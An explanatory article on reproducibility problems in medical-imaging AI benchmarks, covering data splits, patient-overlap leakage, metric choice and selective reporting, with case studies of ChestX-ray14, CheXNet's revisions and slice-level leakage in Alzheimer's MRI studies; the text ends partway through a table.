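# Reproducibility problems in medical-imaging benchmarks: data splits, selective reporting and reimplementation

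## How an imaging result is produced and what it takes to reproduce it

Medical-imaging AI is software that analyses a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray, a brain MRI scan or a retinal photograph, to estimate, for example, whether a disease is present or where a tumour ends. Most current systems are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on example images until the outputs match the answers doctors gave. Separate research groups compare their methods on benchmarks, each of which consists of a shared dataset, a task and a score.

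The comparison depends on other people being able to obtain the same score, and often they cannot. A reproduction is an attempt to obtain a published result again with whatever code and data are available. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2023) distinguishes the problem of failed reproductions from the problem that many papers contain too little information for anyone to attempt one. A result can fail to reproduce even when the paper includes every detail, for instance because the researchers tried so many variants that the one they kept works only on a single dataset.

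### From the patient to the published score

In a hypothetical but typical study, a team wants to show that a neural network can recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, and its paper reports one final result, an accuracy of 0.93. Getting from the patients to that number takes seven steps, and at each step the team makes choices that readers may never learn about.

The team first selects images. It may exclude blurred pictures, children, or cases where the doctors were unsure from a hospital archive, and every exclusion changes how hard the task is. Colliot and colleagues insist that authors who use a public dataset still have to specify which participants and which scans they took, since nobody can repeat the study without that list. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about pictures, states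 its selection clearly. It left out lesions smaller than 20 pixels or larger than a fifth of the image, along with 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings, and notes that the test therefore covers focal lesions that can be erased.

Each image then needs a label, the answer that counts as correct. The label may come from one radiologist, a vote of three, a laboratory test, or a program that searches the written report for the word "pneumonia". Authors do not always say which source they used or how they handled images marked "possible pneumonia". Labels can also be wrong. On 26 of the 288 supposedly lesion-free test images in the erased-lesion study, at least seven of nine comparison models reported a finding, and the study acknowledges that some of these findings may be correct.

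The next step is the split, which divides the dataset into training images, from which the network learns; validation images, on which the team tunes it; and test images, which should be used only at the end. Some dataset makers publish an official split. Where there is none, or where researchers ignore it, each group makes its own, so two scores on the same dataset come from different test images.

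A sentence such as "we divided the data at random, 80 to 20" also leaves unclear whether the team shuffled patients or images. One patient can have ten X-rays, and one MRI scan consists of many slices, so shuffling images puts pictures of the same person in both the training and test sets. Studies of Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI have measured how much this raises scores. A patient-level split prevents it by keeping all images of one person in the same set. With eye photographs, a random division can send a patient's left eye to training and the right eye to the test, as *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) points out. Some datasets have no patient identifiers. The erased-lesion team handled this by keeping near-identical images together. They conceded that two dissimilar images of one person could still be separated,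 and ran an extra analysis without the test cases that most resembled a training image.

Training involves chance because the network starts from random numbers and processes the images in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and a different seed produces a different network with a somewhat different score. To make an identical result possible, Colliot and colleagues want researchers to record the seeds, the data split, the versions of the software and operating system, the model of graphics processor and how the program divides its work among processor threads. They also ask for the pre-processing code, which crops, resizes and cleans the images before they enter the network. Unusually specific pre-processing can make a new method look superior.

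By the end of training, the team has many candidate networks, one for each pass through the data and each combination of settings it tried. The validation images let the team choose among them without using the test set. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, write that in some machine-learning work, researchers instead stop training when the test score peaks or keep the best network from several attempts. Suppose twenty networks each have a true accuracy of 0.90 and are tested on 1,000 images. Chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so the best of twenty independent results would average roughly 0.918, which is 1.87 standard deviations above the true accuracy. This gain comes only from picking the highest score, and it is smaller in practice because networks tested on the same images share many of their errors.

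The erased-lesion paper discloses a milder version of this. Its team had evaluated development versions of the model on the main test set and on four external datasets with 169 cases. They therefore added 76 new cases from one of their sources and 316 from four other datasets. No model had been evaluated on these added cases before the final version was fixed.

Choices made during the test run also affect the result. The team can feed the network several flipped or rotated copies of each X-ray and average the answers (test-time augmentation), or average the answers of several networks (ensembling). Both methods raise scores, but Hicsonmez and colleagues report that researchers sometimes barely mention them or omit them from the code they release. They have also seen researchers exclude difficult samples at this stage. The team also chooses the threshold above which the network's output counts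 as "pneumonia". Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

The last step is to average the results. The 0.93 may be a mean over images or over patients, and it may cover five random seeds or only the best one. It may also come from cross-validation, in which the team splits the data into several parts, holds out each part in turn and trains on the rest. Papers often report the standard deviation across those parts as if it were the trained network's margin of error. Colliot and colleagues object that this standard deviation reflects how the learning procedure varies with the training and validation data, and that the precision of a finished model's score has to be estimated on an independent test set.

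### What the score measures

Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, misleads when disease is rare. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, a program that always answers "healthy" scores 0.90. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, defines it in his lecture slides as half the sum of sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the model finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it clears). By this measure, the same program scores 0.50. But a balanced accuracy of 0.80 can mean a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65, or the reverse. The first model misses 5 of every 100 pneumonia cases, while the second misses 35.

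The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In their worked example, one reader rated 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale, which gives 58 × 51 = 2,958 normal-abnormal pairs. A pair counts 1 if the abnormal image has the higher rating and ½ if the two tie. The pairs total 2,642, so the AUC is 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893. The standard error is 0.032, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.96. Fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gives 0.905 or 0.911, depending on the fitting method, so two papers could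 report AUCs that differ by 0.018 on identical data without either containing a mistake.

The Dice score is the usual measure for outlines, such as the border of a tumour. *Radiological images and machine learning* (2019) defines it as the area that two regions share, divided by the average of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete agreement. If a doctor's outline and a network's outline each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the Dice score is 80 / 100 = 0.80. Intersection over union instead divides the shared area by everything that either outline covers, which gives 80 / 120 = 0.67 for the same pair. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) lists "F₁ score" as a synonym for Dice, so the same measure can appear under different names.

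Choosing a measure is a step that authors may not justify. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, report that biomedical image-analysis competitions used 97 different measures over about 15 years. They also collected the designs of 138 competitions from 2018 to 2022 and found that the organisers of 24% had picked their measures because using them was common practice.

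### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing on new data

Someone who doubts the 0.93 can rerun the team's code on the team's data, write new code from the paper's description, or test the claim on other patients. People call all three "reproducing the result", but a failure means something different in each case.

Colliot and colleagues call the rerun exact reproducibility, and its aim is strictly identical numbers. If an outsider has the data, code, seeds and software versions but gets different numbers, either something needed for the rerun is missing or the paper contains an error. A mismatch is a reason to doubt the record of the experiment, but it doesn't show whether the network recognises pneumonia. A successful rerun is also weak evidence that it does, because a test set full of training images will produce the same inflated score again. Some critics conclude that exact reproduction is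 useful only for catching fraud, which is rare. Colliot and colleagues reply that honest errors are much more common than fraud, and that outsiders with the code and data can find them, including faulty splits.

A looser test keeps the code but changes the seed, the data split or the sample of patients, drawing any new sample from the same population. Colliot and colleagues call this statistical reproducibility. The new score should fall within the error margin of the old one. If it drops sharply under another split, the original experiment may have had data leakage, or the method may have been tuned so closely to one split that it doesn't work on others.

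Reimplementation means writing new code from a paper's description, either because the original code is missing or because one chooses not to use it. Colliot and colleagues think it "delusional" to expect exactly the same results this way, however detailed the paper, so the test is whether the new score comes close. If it doesn't, the description may have left out something that mattered, the second team may have made a mistake, or the first team's score may have been too high. Edward Raff tried to rebuild 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that he could confirm at least three quarters of the claims in 63.5% of the papers, and that the rate rose to 85% where the original authors helped. The rise suggests that many of the failures came from gaps in the description, although authors with solid results may also be more willing to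 help.

Testing the claim on new data, which Colliot and colleagues call conceptual reproducibility, is the hardest kind of test and the most informative for a hospital. The working-paper version by Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), also titled *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, gives the example of patients with the same disorder from different hospitals and with different social backgrounds. When the images come from a source that contributed nothing to training, the test is called external. A lower score on an external test doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. If a paper claims a Dice score of 0.90 ± 0.02 for tumour outlines on scans from 3-tesla MRI machines, a poor result at 1.5 tesla falls outside the claim and shows where the method stops working, while a poor result on comparable 3-tesla scans counts against the claim. Readers can make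 this distinction only if the paper states what it is claiming, and Colliot and colleagues find it worrying that many imaging papers omit even basic facts about who the patients were.

Radiologists often use "reproducibility" to mean that two scans of one patient give the same measurement, such as the same tumour volume. Colliot and colleagues treat this measurement reproducibility separately, and it plays little part in disputes over benchmarks.

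Most papers do not come with the code outsiders would need to attempt a rerun. About 20% of the papers at Medical Imaging with Deep Learning, a specialist conference, had a reproducible code repository between 2018 and 2022, according to a count that Colliot and colleagues cite. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) reports that fewer than 20% of healthcare AI articles in the medical database PubMed link to code. A link does not guarantee that the code is complete or runs. In general machine learning and computer vision, where code sharing had been spreading, Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell markedly in 2025 at all five leading conferences they followed.

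### Leakage and its forms

Leakage, in its narrow sense, occurs when information about the test images reaches the model, or influences the choice of model, before testing. Rerunning the same code on the same data repeats the leakage, so Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, require more than identical numbers. They count a finding as reproducible only if the code and data are available and the data analysis is correct.

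They also define leakage more broadly, to include any spurious link between a model's inputs and the right answer that is caused by how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data and that will be absent in the population the claim is about. They sort these cases into eight types.

| Form of leakage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training images. |
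| Joint pre-processing | To balance the classes, a team multiplies the images of a rare disease and only then splits, so versions of one image land on both sides. |
| Joint feature selection | A team uses the whole dataset, test cases included, to pick the measurements that best separate sick from healthy. |
| Duplicates | The same image sits in the dataset twice, once on each side of the split. |
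| Illegitimate features | The input contains a stand-in for the answer, such as a blood-pressure drug in a model that predicts high blood pressure. |
| Temporal leakage | The claim is about predicting the future, but the test data include cases older than the training data. |
| Non-independence | Training and test images come from the same people. |
| Sampling bias | The test cases do not represent the people the claim covers, for instance because researchers left out borderline cases. |

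Kapoor and Narayanan trace the first four forms to poor separation of training and test data. Choosing a network by its test score has the same cause. They classify patient overlap differently, as a mismatch between the test set and the paper's claim. Overlap is leakage because almost every paper makes a claim about new patients. It would be harmless if the claim were about follow-up scans of patients in the training data.

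Their example of sampling bias is that pneumonia models trained on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from another, because each hospital produces its images slightly differently. A related problem, source confounding, arises when the hospital, scanner or dataset an image came from predicts its label. If most of the pneumonia cases come from hospital A and most of the healthy ones from hospital B, a network can score well by recognising the hospital. Removing duplicates and splitting by patient do not prevent this.

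Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields in which other researchers had documented such errors. The reviews list 294 affected papers in total, and leakage appeared in every review. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in a preprint with nearly the same title, gave different totals of 20 reviews and 329 papers. Their running list on the web, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. Some of the change comes from recounting. They counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected in the preprint, but 16 in the running list. A second radiology review on the list found pitfalls in 39 of 50 papers, and a neuroimaging review found non-independent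 training and test data in 18 of 122. These figures do not estimate how common leakage is across imaging research, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a reproducibility failure does not prove a claim false, since the evidence may be insufficient or the claim may hold more narrowly than stated.

### How much leaked images can raise a score

For duplicates there is a simple way to work out the effect. Let λ be the share of test images that have leaked, a(leaked) the model's accuracy on them and a(clean) its accuracy on the rest. Out of N test images, λN have leaked, and the model gets a(leaked)·λN of them right. It gets a(clean)·(1 − λ)N of the others right. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

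observed accuracy = λ·a(leaked) + (1 − λ)·a(clean).

Suppose 300 of the pneumonia team's 1,000 test images are also in the training set, and the network gets all 300 right and 90% of the other 700. The published accuracy is then 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.93. This exceeds the accuracy on clean images by λ·(a(leaked) − a(clean)), where λ is the leaked fraction of the test set, or 0.03 here. The apparent error rate falls from 10% to 7%, which could be enough for a paper to claim that it beats its rivals.

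The formula also gives a lower bound on accuracy on the clean images. Accuracy on the duplicates cannot exceed 1, so an observed 0.98 with λ = 0.3 implies at least (0.98 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.971 on the clean images. Duplicates on that scale therefore cannot make a poor model score 0.98. Patient overlap can affect far more of the test set. When a team splits MRI slices at random, nearly every test slice has a neighbour from the same scan in the training set. λ is then close to 1, and the observed score gives almost no information about how the model performs on new patients.

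The arithmetic is exact, but attributing the surplus to leakage assumes that leaked and clean images would be equally hard if nothing had leaked, which may not be true. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 28.8% of the images in a brain-tumour test set were near-copies of training images, yet balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average when they removed them. One of their explanations is that the copied images were, if anything, harder.

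*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), a study of images generated from malware, addresses the same difficulty by reweighting the clean images to match the mix of malware families in the leaked ones before comparing accuracy. Its models classified 94.1 to 100% of leaked test images correctly. The researchers also checked whether the smaller training set alone explained the drop in accuracy after deduplication, and found that it did not.

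*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) cautions that the gap in scores between splitting a dataset by image and splitting it by patient is not purely the effect of patient overlap, because the two splits also put different images in the training and test sets.

λ is undefined for some kinds of leakage. If a team chooses its network by test score, the whole test set is compromised even though no particular image has leaked. Source confounding also affects images counted as clean, so a(clean) can be too high.

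The formula also does not apply directly to every measure. Balanced accuracy needs a separate λ for diseased and for healthy images, because sensitivity and specificity each have their own mixture. AUC is computed from pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. If 30% of the test images in each group have leaked, both images have leaked in 9% of the pairs and exactly one has in 42%, so the leak affects 51% of the pairs.

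## ChestX-ray14: one dataset, several test sets

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each image is labelled with up to 14 findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and hernia. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) described an earlier version with 108,948 images of 32,717 patients and eight findings. The labels came from a program that searched the radiologists' written reports, and other researchers have since disputed their accuracy.

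The 14-finding edition was the largest public chest X-ray dataset at the time, and many groups used it as a benchmark. In *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2018) report that the NIH team at first released the images without an official split, so each group made its own. By the time Wang and colleagues published an official split, other groups had already announced record scores on test images they had chosen themselves.

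### How the first papers divided the images

Yao, Poblenz and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to diagnose from scratch by exploiting dependencies among labels*, built a network that predicts the findings one after another, so that each prediction can inform the next. Gündel, Grbic and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks*, list it among the papers that split the dataset randomly by image rather than by patient. They object to this because the dataset has an average of 3.6 images per patient. If 70% of images are randomly assigned to training and a patient has four X-rays, a test image of that patient has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of having at least one other X-ray of the same patient in the training set. With two X-rays, the chance is 70%. Only test patients with a single X-ray are certain to have no images in the training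 set.

The best-known early result came from Stanford University, in *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). The team trained DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer network, and reported the highest AUC so far on all 14 findings. In the first version of the paper, dated 14 November 2017, they split the images at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They did not say whether they kept each patient's images in the same set, and they wrote that the choice of split had an insignificant effect on performance. They compared their scores with those of Yao and colleagues for 13 findings and with those of Wang and colleagues for fibrosis, although neither group had tested on the same images as *CheXNet*.

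Other groups were more careful. According to Baltruschat and colleagues, *Thoracic Disease Identification and Localization with Limited Supervision* (2017) was the only early paper to report five-fold cross-validation. Some groups quickly adopted Wang and colleagues' official split, which separates the images by patient. *Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Thoracic Disease Classification and Localization* (2018) follows it with 76,524 training, 10,000 validation and 25,596 test images. *Deep Generative Classifiers for Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Chest X-ray Images* (2018) also follows it, but sets aside a random eighth of the non-test images, about 10,800, for validation. The official list fixes only the test set, so groups that follow it can still use different images to train their networks and choose the final one.

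### The same network on two patient-level splits

Gündel and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much the test set matters. They trained the same kind of network, also based on DenseNet-121, on the official split and on their own random patient-level split. The mean AUC over the 14 findings was 0.807 on the official split and 0.841 on the random one. Neither split puts the same patient in both the training and test sets, so patient overlap cannot explain any of the difference.

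The random split they reported gave a slightly higher score than average. Over several random splits, their mean AUC averaged 0.831, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the typical gap from the official split is closer to 0.024 than 0.034. Baltruschat and colleagues found almost the same gap with another network. Their 50-layer model, which also uses the patient's age and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, averaged 0.822 over five random patient-level splits and 0.795 on the official one.

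| Network | Test set | Mean AUC, 14 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2017 | Random images | 0.803 |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, first version | Random images, patients not mentioned | 0.842 |
| Gündel and colleagues | One random patient-level split | 0.841 |
| Baltruschat and colleagues, 50 layers | Five random patient-level splits | 0.822 |
| Gündel and colleagues | Official split | 0.807 |
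| Baltruschat and colleagues, 50 layers | Official split | 0.795 |
| Wang and colleagues | Official split | 0.745 |

The first two means are averages of the per-finding AUCs that Rajpurkar and colleagues list.

Ranked by the last column alone, CheXNet is well ahead of Gündel and colleagues' result on the official split, but their network does just as well as CheXNet when its test images come from a random split. The scores from Yao's group show the same effect. The group's 2017 method had a mean AUC of 0.803 on random images. Five months later, its newer method had a mean of 0.761 on the official split, as quoted by Baltruschat and colleagues, and the AUC for hernia had dropped from 0.914 to 0.775. Both the method and the test set changed, so their effects cannot be separated here, but a worse method is the less likely explanation.

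Not every score is lower on the official split. For Wang and colleagues' original network, Gündel and colleagues quote an average AUC of 0.745 on the official split, while the AUCs quoted by Rajpurkar and colleagues average 0.738. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs.

The table also suggests that patient overlap did not raise CheXNet's score by much, since its 0.842 does not stand out from the patient-level results. This evidence is weak, because Gündel and colleagues used images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels while CheXNet used 224 × 224, and neither team scored one network under both kinds of split. A small effect is plausible, though, because a patient's findings change between visits. A pneumothorax may be gone on the next X-ray, so recognising the patient helps a network less than it would for a lasting condition such as Alzheimer's disease.

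### Why one patient-level split can be harder than another

Gündel and colleagues noticed that the official test set has about three times as many images per patient as the training set, which the totals put at roughly nine versus three. The test set contains about 9% of the patients but 23% of the images. Someone with nine chest X-rays has probably been ill for a while, and it is harder to rank pneumonia above other very sick lungs than above the clear lungs of someone who came for a single check.

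Follow-up X-rays also have less complete labels. Doctors often order one to answer a specific question, such as whether a pneumothorax has disappeared, and Gündel and colleagues suspect that the report then omits other findings still visible in the image. Because the labelling program labels images from the report, it marks those findings as absent, and a network that correctly detects them is scored as wrong.

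A short calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let A be the AUC with complete labels and f the share of supposedly negative test images that do show the finding. When the AUC compares a labelled case with one of these unlabelled cases, the network has no reason to prefer either and wins half the time. The measured value is then

measured AUC = (1 − f)·A + f·0.5.

With A = 0.841 and f = 0.10, the result is 0.807, which would account for the whole gap between Gündel and colleagues' two splits. But f would have to be 10% for every finding, which is far too high for rare ones. Only 227 images in the entire dataset are labeled as hernia, and the official test set alone would need to contain about 2,500 more unlabeled cases. At most, missing labels could explain much of the gap for common findings.

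The gap varies widely between findings. In Gündel and colleagues' results it is 0.061 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), 0.059 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and 0.057 for both pleural effusion and oedema, but only 0.007 for infiltration and 0.002 for fibrosis. A general disadvantage of the official test set would not produce this pattern, so the causes must differ between findings, and chance is one of them.

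### Rare findings and the luck of the draw

Chance matters most when there are few positive images, and Baltruschat and colleagues measured its effect. They made five random patient-level splits, each with 70% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The number of test patients varied because some people have many more X-rays than others. The second split had 5,817 test patients and the fifth had 6,245, although both test sets contained 22,420 images.

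They then trained eight versions of their network on every split. For pleural effusion, which has 13,317 positive images, the standard deviation of the AUC across the five splits was between 0.002 and 0.004. For hernia, which has only 227, it reached 0.045 in the version with high-resolution images. A fifth of 227 is about 45 positive test images, and with that many, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.03 for an AUC of 0.9. Several of the hernia images may show the same person, which reduces the effective sample size further. Sampling alone therefore accounts for most of the spread, and the rest can come from training, since each split also changes which hernias the network learns from.

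This variation between splits is enough to produce record scores. When Baltruschat and colleagues compared their network's average over the five splits with the best published scores, it had the highest AUC for two findings, effusion and consolidation. When they used the best of the five splits for each finding, the same network had the highest AUC for pneumonia, oedema and hernia as well. A group that uses only one split cannot know whether that split raised its scores.

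Some of CheXNet's 14 records mean little because its lead was within the usual variation between data splits. Its AUC for cardiomegaly was 0.9048 against 0.904 for Yao and colleagues, a lead of less than 0.001, while the standard deviation between splits in Baltruschat and colleagues' networks was 0.003 to 0.018. Its lead for hernia was 0.025, also within the usual spread. Its leads for emphysema (0.926 against 0.829) and masses (0.862 against 0.792) were much larger, and a lucky split is very unlikely to explain them. CheXNet was probably a better network than its predecessors, but a comparison across different test sets could not support the claim that it was better on all 14 findings.

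Network design also affects the score. On the official test images, Baltruschat and colleagues' mean AUC rose from 0.785 to 0.806 when they reduced the network from 101 layers to 38. That brought it within 0.001 of Gündel and colleagues' result, which Baltruschat and colleagues say used about 185,000 additional X-rays. A paper might report a gain of 0.02 for a new method, but this is smaller than the gap between the official split and a typical random one.

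### CheXNet's revisions and its 420-image pneumonia test

CheXNet became famous for a separate experiment on pneumonia alone. Four Stanford radiologists, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, labelled 420 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared each radiologist's labels with the majority vote of the other three. They compared the network's output with the majority vote of each of the four possible groups of three radiologists. The network's AUC was 0.788, and the points showing the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity lay below its curve. Stanford Medicine's *algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists* (2017) told the public that the algorithm had outperformed all four.

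Readers of the paper's first version could not rule out leakage in this test. That version states that the team randomly divided the entire dataset into 80% for training and 20% for validation, but the 420 test images come from the same dataset. Taken literally, this means that about 336 of the test images were used for training and the other 84 were used to help select the final network. The wording may just have been careless. Even if it was accurate, the radiologists' labels were new, so the network could at most have learned the report-based labels for these images.

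According to Gichoya and Borstelmann in *Will the computer see you now?*, the team had revised the paper three times by January 2018, when most of CheXNet's authors took part in an online discussion. A later version splits the dataset by patient. Its patient counts for training, validation and testing add up to 30,805, which is everyone in the dataset, but its image counts add up to only 105,408. The paper does not explain the missing 6,712 images. The most likely reason is harmless, since the team would have had to set aside the test patients' other X-rays to keep those patients out of training. The 420 test images come from at most 420 people, so those people would need an average of at least 16 further X-rays each. That is far above the dataset's average of 3.6 per patient, but drawing images instead of patients favours people with many images, and Gichoya and Borstelmann report that patients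 with more than one X-ray tended to have a lot of them.

The revisions also changed the comparison with the radiologists. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist who had examined the dataset independently, praised the Stanford team in the discussion for correcting a flaw that had biased the scoring against the human readers. The corrected version uses the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive calls that are right. CheXNet still scored higher than the radiologists' average of 0.387, but lower than the fourth radiologist, a specialist in chest imaging, who scored 0.442. The corrected results show that the network beat the average of the four readers, but they no longer support the announcement that it had beaten every one of them.

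The radiologists' average F1 of 0.387 also shows how little they agreed with one another about pneumonia, and their agreement was the standard for judging the network. Gichoya and Borstelmann explain that the team sampled the images to include at least 50 positive cases of every finding, so the mix of diseases is unlike that of a normal clinic, which affects precision and F1. The radiologists also saw only one frontal image, with no patient history or earlier X-rays. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged this and expected this setup to underestimate what radiologists can do.

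### Fifty retrainings of CheXNet

In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) tested the effect of changing only the random seed while keeping the data fixed. They divided the dataset once into 78,468 training, 11,219 validation and 22,433 test images, then trained an open-source reimplementation of CheXNet 50 times. Every run started from the same DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so the seed changed only the order in which the network saw the X-rays.

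Published descriptions of CheXNet disagree about its initial weights, which can mislead someone trying to rebuild it. In the first version of the CheXNet paper, from November 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that the network started from random weights. Zech and colleagues, like Gichoya and Borstelmann, describe it as starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Someone who followed the November 2017 text would have built a different system from the one they describe. Zech and colleagues also used stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimisation method than Adam, which Rajpurkar and colleagues had used.

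The reproduction succeeded by the usual standard. The AUC, averaged over the 50 runs and 14 findings, was 0.836, against 0.842 in CheXNet's first version. A change of split can cause a much larger difference. The scores were also stable between runs. For each finding, Zech and colleagues measured the gap between the second-lowest and second-highest of the 50 AUCs. It was 0.004 for effusion, 0.023 for pneumonia and 0.067 for hernia, again the least stable finding.

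The predictions for individual patients were much less stable. Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays in the test set by predicted risk of a finding in each of the 50 runs. On average, an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart. One X-ray was at the 48th percentile for pneumonia in one run and the 95th in another. The highest predicted probability for an image was typically about 12 times the lowest. Two hospitals that installed different networks from these runs could get different answers for the same patient, even though the networks' published AUCs would look the same.

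AUC can hide this because it averages over all pairs of one image with the finding and one without. With 22,433 test images and a finding present in 5% of them, there are about 24 million such pairs. If a new seed moves one pneumonia case down the ranking and another up, the AUC barely changes. A reproducible AUC therefore shows how well a training recipe works on a population, but very little about whether two networks trained with that recipe would give a particular patient the same result.

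Zech and colleagues also found a simple way to make the predictions more consistent. They split the 50 networks into five groups of ten and averaged the predictions within each group. The standard deviation of a prediction, as a share of its mean, fell from 0.543 for single networks to 0.169 for the averages.

Their work also indicates how uncertain the 420-image pneumonia test is. They built a test set of 792 images with a similar mixture of findings, and the usual 95% interval for its pneumonia AUC was 0.137 wide on average. An interval of that width around CheXNet's 0.788 would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. Changing only the seed moved the pneumonia AUC on those 792 images by 0.054. With a small test set, the choice of images is a larger source of error than the seed, and running more seeds doesn't reduce that error.

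### A 2026 split of the same dataset

The official split has existed since about 2018, but researchers still make their own. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, held out 20% of the patients. Because rare findings make random splits uneven, they generated 50 patient-level splits with seeds 0 to 49 and kept the one in which the frequencies of the 14 findings were most similar in the training and test sets. Their measure of imbalance was 0.0094 for that split and 0.0296 for the worst of the 50. The chosen test set has 21,834 images of 6,161 patients, or 3.5 images per patient, compared with about nine in the official test set.

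Chapagai and colleagues chose one split out of 50 by how common the findings were, not by how well a network scored. Their procedure removes some of the bad luck that Baltruschat and colleagues measured for hernia, and because they give the seeds, others can try to rebuild the split. Their result is still not comparable with those on the official split. Their DenseNet-121 reached a mean AUC of 0.847, with a 95% interval from 0.838 to 0.854. This is 0.040 above the official-split score that Gündel and colleagues reported eight years earlier with the same basic architecture, but only 0.006 above the score Gündel and colleagues obtained on a random patient-level split.

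Chapagai and colleagues also tested the network on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on the labels. On the ten comparable findings, the mean AUC rose from 0.829 on the NIH images to 0.893 on the Hanoi images. Networks usually do worse at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues attribute the rise to the cleaner labels, but the Hanoi images were also more uniform, since all of them showed adults with the X-ray beam passing from back to front. The change in the same network's score was almost twice the gap between Gündel and colleagues' two splits.

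## Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI: images of one person on both sides of the split

Patient overlap probably had little effect on CheXNet's score, but in Alzheimer's research it can make a network that classifies only two in three brain images correctly look almost perfect. Many teams train on flat slices of three-dimensional scans, because well-known networks for photographs take flat images and because one scan can supply more than a hundred slices. Neighbouring slices are about a millimetre apart and look almost identical, so a random split by slice puts near-copies of almost every test slice in the training set.

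The network can then learn what each person's brain looks like, along with the noise of the scanner, and associate these with that person's label. Every slice from a patient has the same label, so recognising the patient gives the right answer each time, but this shortcut doesn't work for new patients.

In *More slices, less truth*, Glavaški and Velicki (2022) used heart scans to test whether networks can recognise people in this way. They used MRI images of 45 people in four groups, three with different heart conditions and one healthy. When they held out a random 10% of the images, the network put 2.1% of them in the wrong group. It did slightly better when trained to identify which of the 45 people an image came from, with an error rate of 1.5%. When the test images came from people who had contributed nothing to training, the error rate for the disease group rose to 46.8%. That figure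 is rough because the test set contained only four people, one from each group, so misclassifying one person's images could change it by about 25 percentage points.

### The same networks under two splits

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks twice, once with all of each person's slices in the same part of the split and once with the slices shuffled. The Alzheimer's scans came from two public collections, the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). The scans for newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease came from the public Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI) and a small private dataset called Versilia. Each dataset had equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so guessing would score about 50%.

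From every scan they kept the eight slices with the most varied grey levels. They used three networks pretrained on everyday photographs: ResNet-18 and two versions of VGG16, one with only its last layers retrained and one retrained throughout. They scored the networks by cross-validation, but the paper gives the number of folds as five in one place and ten in another. With five folds, the chance that none of the other seven slices from a test slice's scan is in the training set is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, so practically the whole test set has leaked.

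| Dataset | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice | Mean gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66.0–68.9% | 94.2–99.0% | 29.7 |
| OASIS, ten small samples | 34 each | 54.3–57.5% | 99.0–99.3% | 43.8 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66.5–70.1% | 95.2–96.9% | 27.4 |
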